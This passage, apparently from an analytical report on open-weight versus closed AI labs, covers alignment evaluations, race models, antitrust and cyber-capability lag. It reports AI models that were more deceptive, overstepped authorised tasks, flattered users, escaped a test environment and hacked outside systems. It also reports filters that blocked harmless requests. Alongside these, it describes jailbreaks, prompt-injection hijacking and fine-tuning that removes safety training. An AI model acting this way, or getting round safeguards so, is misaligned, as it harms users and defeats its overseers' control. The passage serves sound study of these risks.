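| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | open | 3.80 | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | open | 3.77 | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | closed | 3.72 | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | closed | 3.66 | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | open | 3.51 | 57.4% |

Petrova and Burden tested five closed models from Google and xAI, and only Gemini 3.0 Pro had a higher mean score than the best models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Google or xAI overtook Anthropic and OpenAI in capability, there would be much weaker support for the claim that the leading closed models are better aligned than open-weight ones.

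Differences between developers do not explain the whole gap, however. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 Mini in the same month, and gpt-oss-120b's pass rate was 12 points lower. OpenAI may put more work into the models it sells, or the two models may differ in other ways that affect their scores.

A Claude model judged other Claude models in this study, which raises an obvious concern about bias. Petrova and Burden had people rate 50 of the conversations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's. They also found negligible bias towards Claude. But people and the judge rarely agreed on which fault a bad response showed, so the ranking is more reliable than any explanation of it. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others, which makes a single overall score more meaningful.

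*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a much larger gap when it tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. The median closed model violated the safety rules in 23.7% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the median open-weight model. The two groups may also differ in size and age, which the researchers examined as separate factors. Keeping the weights private does not make a model safe, since GPT-3.5, an old closed model, violated the rules in 93.3% of cases.

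None of these results covers the newest models. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability but not its alignment in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Agarwal (2026) examined misalignment and honesty in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, using two set-ups. One was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a filter. The other was the published weights at another host, with neither. An open-weight model can reach users in both forms, and an alignment score for one may not apply to the other.

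The public record of failures can't replace such tests, because some developers look for failures much harder than others. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own models' misconduct and published what it found. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparisons of open and closed models should allow for such differences in what outsiders can observe. Claude has more published incidents than GLM, but this is very weak evidence of which model is better aligned.

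### Refusals, hijacking and censorship

Much of the evidence cited against open-weight models is about safeguards or security, not alignment. The best example is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 for the US government in July 2026. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack step by step. CAISI infers that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when the request is not openly malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

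The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. This result is compatible with CAISI's assessment if SaferAI's hacking tasks resembled CAISI's step-by-step tasks more than its openly malicious requests.

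Some of the closed models' advantage comes from safeguards outside the model. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that customers encounter, but it ran GLM-5.2 from the weights on its own servers. This fairly compares what an attacker can get, but it may credit a model with refusals that a separate filter produced. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can at least patch these.

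Hijacking is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. A model that obeys them is dangerous, but it may have no harmful aims of its own. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70.0% of the time and indirect ones 32.8%. Its safety was substantially worse than that of every closed model in the comparison.

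In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. If a developer trains a model to follow censorship rules, the model does what the developer intended, but its users are worse off. Whether this political bias counts as misalignment depends on whether the developer's intention is legitimate. Such bias would not show that the model deceives its developer or resists correction, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test for either.

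Closed models have a clearer advantage in preventing misuse than in alignment, though the two may be related, because a company that is careful about one is probably careful about the other.

### How long safeguards last in open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

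*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally, even when the data is ordinary and harmless. A hospital that adapts a model to its records might do this without noticing. Tests of the original weights therefore guarantee little about the thousands of modified copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluators study what a model can do after someone has deliberately trained it to cause harm.

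Releasing a model's weights probably puts its refusals at more risk than its alignment. Criminals have a strong reason to remove refusals, but few people want a model that lies to them or ignores their instructions. Most deliberate tampering should therefore not be aimed at a model's honesty towards its user, though it could damage that honesty as a side effect.

Closed labs have an advantage when a model turns out to be misaligned after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

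Filtering the training data is a more durable safeguard, because if a model never reads detailed material on a dangerous subject, nobody can restore that knowledge just by removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. The version that combined this filter with two further safeguards, added after the main training, resisted tampering better than any previous model.

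Casper and colleagues report that a more selective, multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it still discarded many harmless documents. They also cite a study in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Its success seems to depend on details that developers often don't report. It is also unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A user can also give a model a document that was not in its training data. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering take a lot of resources.

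Filtering training data also does more to prevent misuse than to improve alignment. It works best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. Studies that filtered data to change simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse, did not produce lasting results. Dishonesty and overstepping are also tendencies, and developers cannot remove them by leaving out material on a particular subject.

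### What outsiders have learned from open weights

Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can study these models in ways that closed labs rarely allow. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, repeat another team's test exactly, look inside the model and change it. A closed lab can change the model behind its service at any time, so an outsider who gets a different result a month later may not know why.

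This research has produced important findings, many unwelcome to developers. Researchers used open weights to show how easily fine-tuning removes safety training. The experiments described earlier, in which student models picked up their teachers' recklessness, also depended on open weights. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of the work, including *Deep Ignorance*, points towards remedies.

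Closed labs can read all of this research, so it may improve their models' alignment as much as their rivals'. It is therefore a reason to publish weights, but it won't necessarily narrow the difference in alignment between closed and open-weight models. Its main limitation is that some problems may appear first in the most capable models, which outsiders can examine only on the labs' terms. For instance, Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 comes from the model's internal activity, and nobody without access to the weights can repeat the measurement. Researchers with enough hardware could run a similar check on Kimi K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission.

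## How competition affects the time and care spent on safety

Aligning a model takes time, because staff have to test it, trace the faults they find, retrain it and test it again, while their rivals keep working. The lead argument's fifth premise is that a lab can stay ahead without cutting this work short. Economic models of AI races mostly suggest that a lab with a close rival will be tempted to cut it short. The labs' conduct in 2026 is more mixed, since they weakened some promises but also held back at least one finished model.

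### A race decided by the winner's precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

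A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

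*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

because any further precautions would tempt the second team to drop its own and take the lead.

A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that full precautions take ten months. The size of the leading team's lead then determines the risk as follows.

| Leader's lead | Δ | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
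|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 months | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 months | 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

A large lead protects safety work, as the lead argument assumes, but a small one protects very little of it, and hostility between rivals makes this worse. Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian government might gain permanent military superiority through AI, corresponds to a hostility level (*e*) close to 1. A lab that shares this fear and has a Chinese rival close behind has the strongest reason to hurry.

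Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
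| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

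In this model, teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't see a rival close behind has no reason to react to it. AI labs can see their rivals' capability, at least in part, because public benchmarks rank every released model within days. Openness should also increase the risk in the model, since sharing methods and weights shrinks leads and lets more teams compete.

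In the model, one AI settles everything and each team chooses its precautions once. In the real race, the top position has changed hands every few months, and labs can learn from one release before the next. There is some evidence that people respond to a race much as the model's second team does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a race game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. However, a game with small stakes is only a rough guide to what a company would do.

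### Models in which rivals slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Knowledge of safety advances at a steady rate, and if either firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is high, the firms pace themselves by racing only until their capability matches safety knowledge, then advancing no faster than that knowledge does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

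Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept to the pace of safety research. Both would be better off keeping to that pace only if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. Appeals to self-interest would not stop an executive who puts the risk at 1% from racing.

This model reverses the earlier result about information. If a firm can hide a new capability until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive. Transparency therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. The results differ because the firms in this model can always respond to one another, while Armstrong's teams never can. Labs are more like these firms, and the gap between a model's internal use and its release, which may have been 105 days for Mythos, allows the kind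 of secrecy that undermines pacing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In its scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the labs would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The labs race because whoever arrives earlier wins more of the market, and because each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Competition for the market accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and following the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

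The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. The common rule is also more drastic than it sounds. Because the labs' computing power doubles every six months, halving the share used for capability research delays the end point only from 18 months to 22. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, delaying it to 69 months would require cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%, which is nearly a halt.

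Gan also makes the opposite prediction about openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would face all the danger that its own research added. The labs would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan acknowledges that real open-weight releases are far from this ideal. They come late and leave much of the research private. A Chinese company that publishes weights months after the leaders reached the same level does not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from competing for first place.

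### How much safety work a lead can pay for

A lab can use its lead for safety by pausing to study a model before building a stronger one. It can also accept a handicap, such as filters that sometimes block harmless requests, as those on Fable 5 did. Both reduce its lead, and it probably won't give up so much that it falls behind its competitors.

Gan's calibration gives a rough idea of what a pause might achieve. In it, each month of safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%, so a six-week pause would lower it by 11%, three months by 23% and ten months by 58%. The model already in use would still pose a danger during the pause. The 8% is fitted to the same scenario, so the comparison between pauses is more informative than any single figure.

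The rival that limits such a pause is usually another closed lab. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quoted Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, who counted at least five frontier labs and said that one overtook another on some benchmark every week. By October, GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the new version of the Intelligence Index, while the best open-weight model was 12 points behind. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, whereas most estimates put open-weight models three to ten months behind.

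The difference is smaller on some measures. On the Progress Index, Moonshot's customers had a model at Fable 5.1's level after 52 days, barely later than Google's customers did on Epoch's index. But a lab deciding whether to delay a release has to consider the rival that could take its customers first, and on the harder tests that rival is clearly another closed lab.

If Anthropic stopped on its own, it might have about six weeks before a competitor caught up. If all the closed labs stopped together, the open-weight developers would become the nearest rivals and the pause could last for months. It might last longer than the open-weight developers' current lag, because followers who borrow from the leaders would have less and less to copy. Banning open weights would therefore give a closed lab little extra time for safety work as long as its closed rivals kept going.

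### What the labs promised and what they did

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted safety rules that depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case.

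This reasoning applies better to misuse than to misalignment. If criminals can already get help with an attack from one company's model, filters on a second model prevent less harm. But a second misaligned model adds a separate danger. If two labs each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. Clauses of this kind also give the least careful frontier developer some influence over everyone else's standards. That developer could be an open-weight company, even one too far behind the leading labs to limit how long they could pause.

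In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors continued. The company still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Gan's results partly support Kaplan. When one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains some safety but much less than it would from a common rule. Anthropic's remaining promise applies only when it believes it has a lead, so a rival six weeks behind could be a reason not to act on it.

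OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a lab under competitive pressure can still hold back a model. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay lasted weeks, about as long as a lab can easily wait when its rivals are weeks behind.

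In late September OpenAI also paused training, for the second time, after AI agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But both decisions followed serious failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

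Anthropic's critics think it has let competition set its standards. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

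Anthropic's answer, in effect, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful labs should be at the frontier. A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself. But every lab can use the same defence, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The time a lab spends on safety would then depend on how close its rivals are, even if its own researchers thought the model needed longer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seemed to think the whole industry needed more time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

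### Whether care pays

Competition can also reward care. Customers for whom mistakes are expensive will pay much more for a reliable model, and a lab that ships an unreliable one could lose them to a rival. Insurers have a similar interest, because they pay for accidents and can charge more to cover a carelessly built system.

How much of this reward reaches the lab depends on its bargaining power. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains over fees with the firms that build on its model. These firms also invest in safety before they compete for customers. A provider with little bargaining power would keep only a small part of the value its safety work created, and it might be tempted to leave some of that work to those firms.

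Customers and insurers mostly reward labs for preventing failures that someone notices and pays for. They have less reason to pay for research on whether a model would behave well in situations that have never occurred. A catastrophe would hurt people who never bought the model, and the lab could lose no more than its assets, however great the damage. Market pressure should therefore improve reliability in ordinary use more than the kind of alignment the lead argument depends on.

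Governments can change companies' incentives to spend time and care on safety. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June showed that a suspected weakness in a model's safeguards can keep a company's newest product off the market for weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies and the White House agreed in August on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. But the government kept the framework's contents private, which annoyed smaller labs. Because customers can't read the standard, a lab is unlikely to attract them by meeting it.

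Labs may also copy one another's good practice, and Anthropic has long hoped to start such a "race to the top". Some evidence supports this hope. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, doubts that this shows Anthropic's influence, since all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Labs can also copy weaker rules. Once one company has dropped a promise to pause, its rivals can do the same with less damage to their reputations.

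### Coordination and antitrust law

An agreement to slow down would remove the main reason for labs to hurry, and by the summer of 2026 many people in the industry wanted one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab thought it could risk slowing down alone.

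On 12 September Amodei went further and called for labs to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation, but they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down.

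American antitrust law treats some forms of cooperation between labs very differently from others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several forms, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety work, and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. Labs already do some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic ran alignment tests on each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

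A joint pause is legally much riskier, because courts are very suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) responds to Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated, verified pause and warns that antitrust law might prevent it. A safety motive may not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

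Labs have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, with little success so far. A Trump administration official called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had already warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration in April (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown agreed among the leading labs could protect their position and prices as well as the public.

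Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too. One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can, for example, tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Guidance would probably be enough to protect joint testing and the sharing of accident reports. It would give a pause less protection, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers from suing, as four of them already have.

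A legal limit that applied to every lab would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. The government has chosen a weaker measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Audits might still make labs put more effort into safety, but the gain could be modest. Even if every lab had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety research, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%.

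Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on the speed of development, but a minor one to most other joint safety work. Removing that obstacle would not be enough to make a long pause possible, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's proposed pause requires frontier labs in several countries to stop at the same time, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. American labs could stop without China for a few months, until Moonshot or another Chinese developer caught up.

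## The time defenders have before open-weight models catch up

A few months' lead is also useful even if nobody pauses development. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders have a preparation window, which is the time they have to prepare before everyone can download an equivalent model.

The window requires less of the closed labs than the lead argument does, since their models do not have to dominate anything and their lead does not have to grow. The benefit is also smaller, because the window only delays the spread of the ability. The delay is useful only if the lab keeps the ability from attackers and shares it with defenders, and the defenders act before open-weight models catch up.

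The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where testers can safely measure attacks on simulated networks and a software company can patch millions of machines.

### What a few months are worth

In an invented example, a new model can find a set of flaws in a program, and the program's maintainers use the model to fix the same share of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows the share of the original flaws still unfixed when an equally good open-weight model arrives.

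| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Window of 4 months | Window of 7 months | Window of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% | 20% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 3% |

If maintainers fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month, having seven months instead of four cuts the number left at the end by two thirds. Those who fix 5% a month gain little from any of these windows. Working faster can also help more than having more time, since fixing 30% a month for four months leaves fewer flaws than fixing 15% a month for seven. An attacker may need only one flaw, and a program that started with a thousand would still have about 80 after seven months of fixes at 30% a month.

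Maintainers cannot plan around a known deadline either, because nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match today's best model until they have matched it.

Defenders also have less time against some attackers than against others. A developer has its own model before it publishes the weights, and so does any government it shares the model with. Others may steal a closed model or get round its safeguards. The delay therefore mainly affects people who have to wait for the weights to be published.

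### Measurements of the lag in hacking

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to eight that usually require more than ten years of security experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

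AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Together the two tests give a lag of four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

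AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because a step was too hard or because it lost track of a long task.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs do not help if the model always fails at the same step.

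Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They used the same network and also ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit, which gives the attacker control of the target. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the closed models' scores.

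| Model | Average ExploitBench score | Full exploits, out of 41 | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Best closed models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in.

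These results are compatible with a lag of four to seven months, although they look much worse for open-weight models than that lag suggests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, which widened the score gap but not the lag. AISI warned in its July study that it could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

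The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, as the US government alleges, the training data would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If so, the filters gave defenders slightly more time as a side effect.

The extra time for defenders did not last long, because a developer can also train a model on its own hacking exercises. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and all of its gains came from later training, during which its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. It scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score, while Claude Fable 5 scored 78%. On CyberGym,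 which tests only the ability to find flaws, it scored 84.5%, just ahead of Fable 5 at 83.8%, so that test alone would suggest that GLM-5.3 had already caught up.

In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which tracks how well models can write exploits for realistic systems. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag looks longer than AISI's range for short tasks, but part of the difference may come from when it was measured. Mantell and Stewart's summary of 23 October compared GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If that means six to seven months before October, the figure includes the roughly seven weeks since Z.ai published the weights, and the lag at release was about five months.

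The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. It uses three new simulated networks with stronger defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the easiest network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came within two steps of the end. These differences mean little with so few runs, and AISI did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag had hardly changed since July.

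The hacking abilities that open-weight models gain when they catch up have become much more serious. In July Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 17 steps out of 32 on the older network, which had no defensive software. By December an open-weight model could sometimes get through a company network with up-to-date antivirus software, at about $42 per success. Neither model could break into the third network, which has no known weakness, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run. Defenders therefore have a new window before open-weight models gain this more serious ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

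Some writers had concluded much earlier that defenders had run out of time. In June, Uren (2026) argued on Lawfare that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That was premature for the most serious attacks, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest American models. But the argument had some force for more ordinary attacks. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, pointed out that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 on eight high-end chips in a warehouse, where no company would see how the attacker was using it.

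### Early access for defenders

The clearest example of a preparation window is one Anthropic created deliberately. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it judged the model too good at hacking for general sale and gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

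The most detailed results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One of the bugs was 20 years old. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and the company's engineers, who had become much better at steering such models and at separating real flaws from false alarms. Another Mozilla post, *The zero-days are numbered*, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

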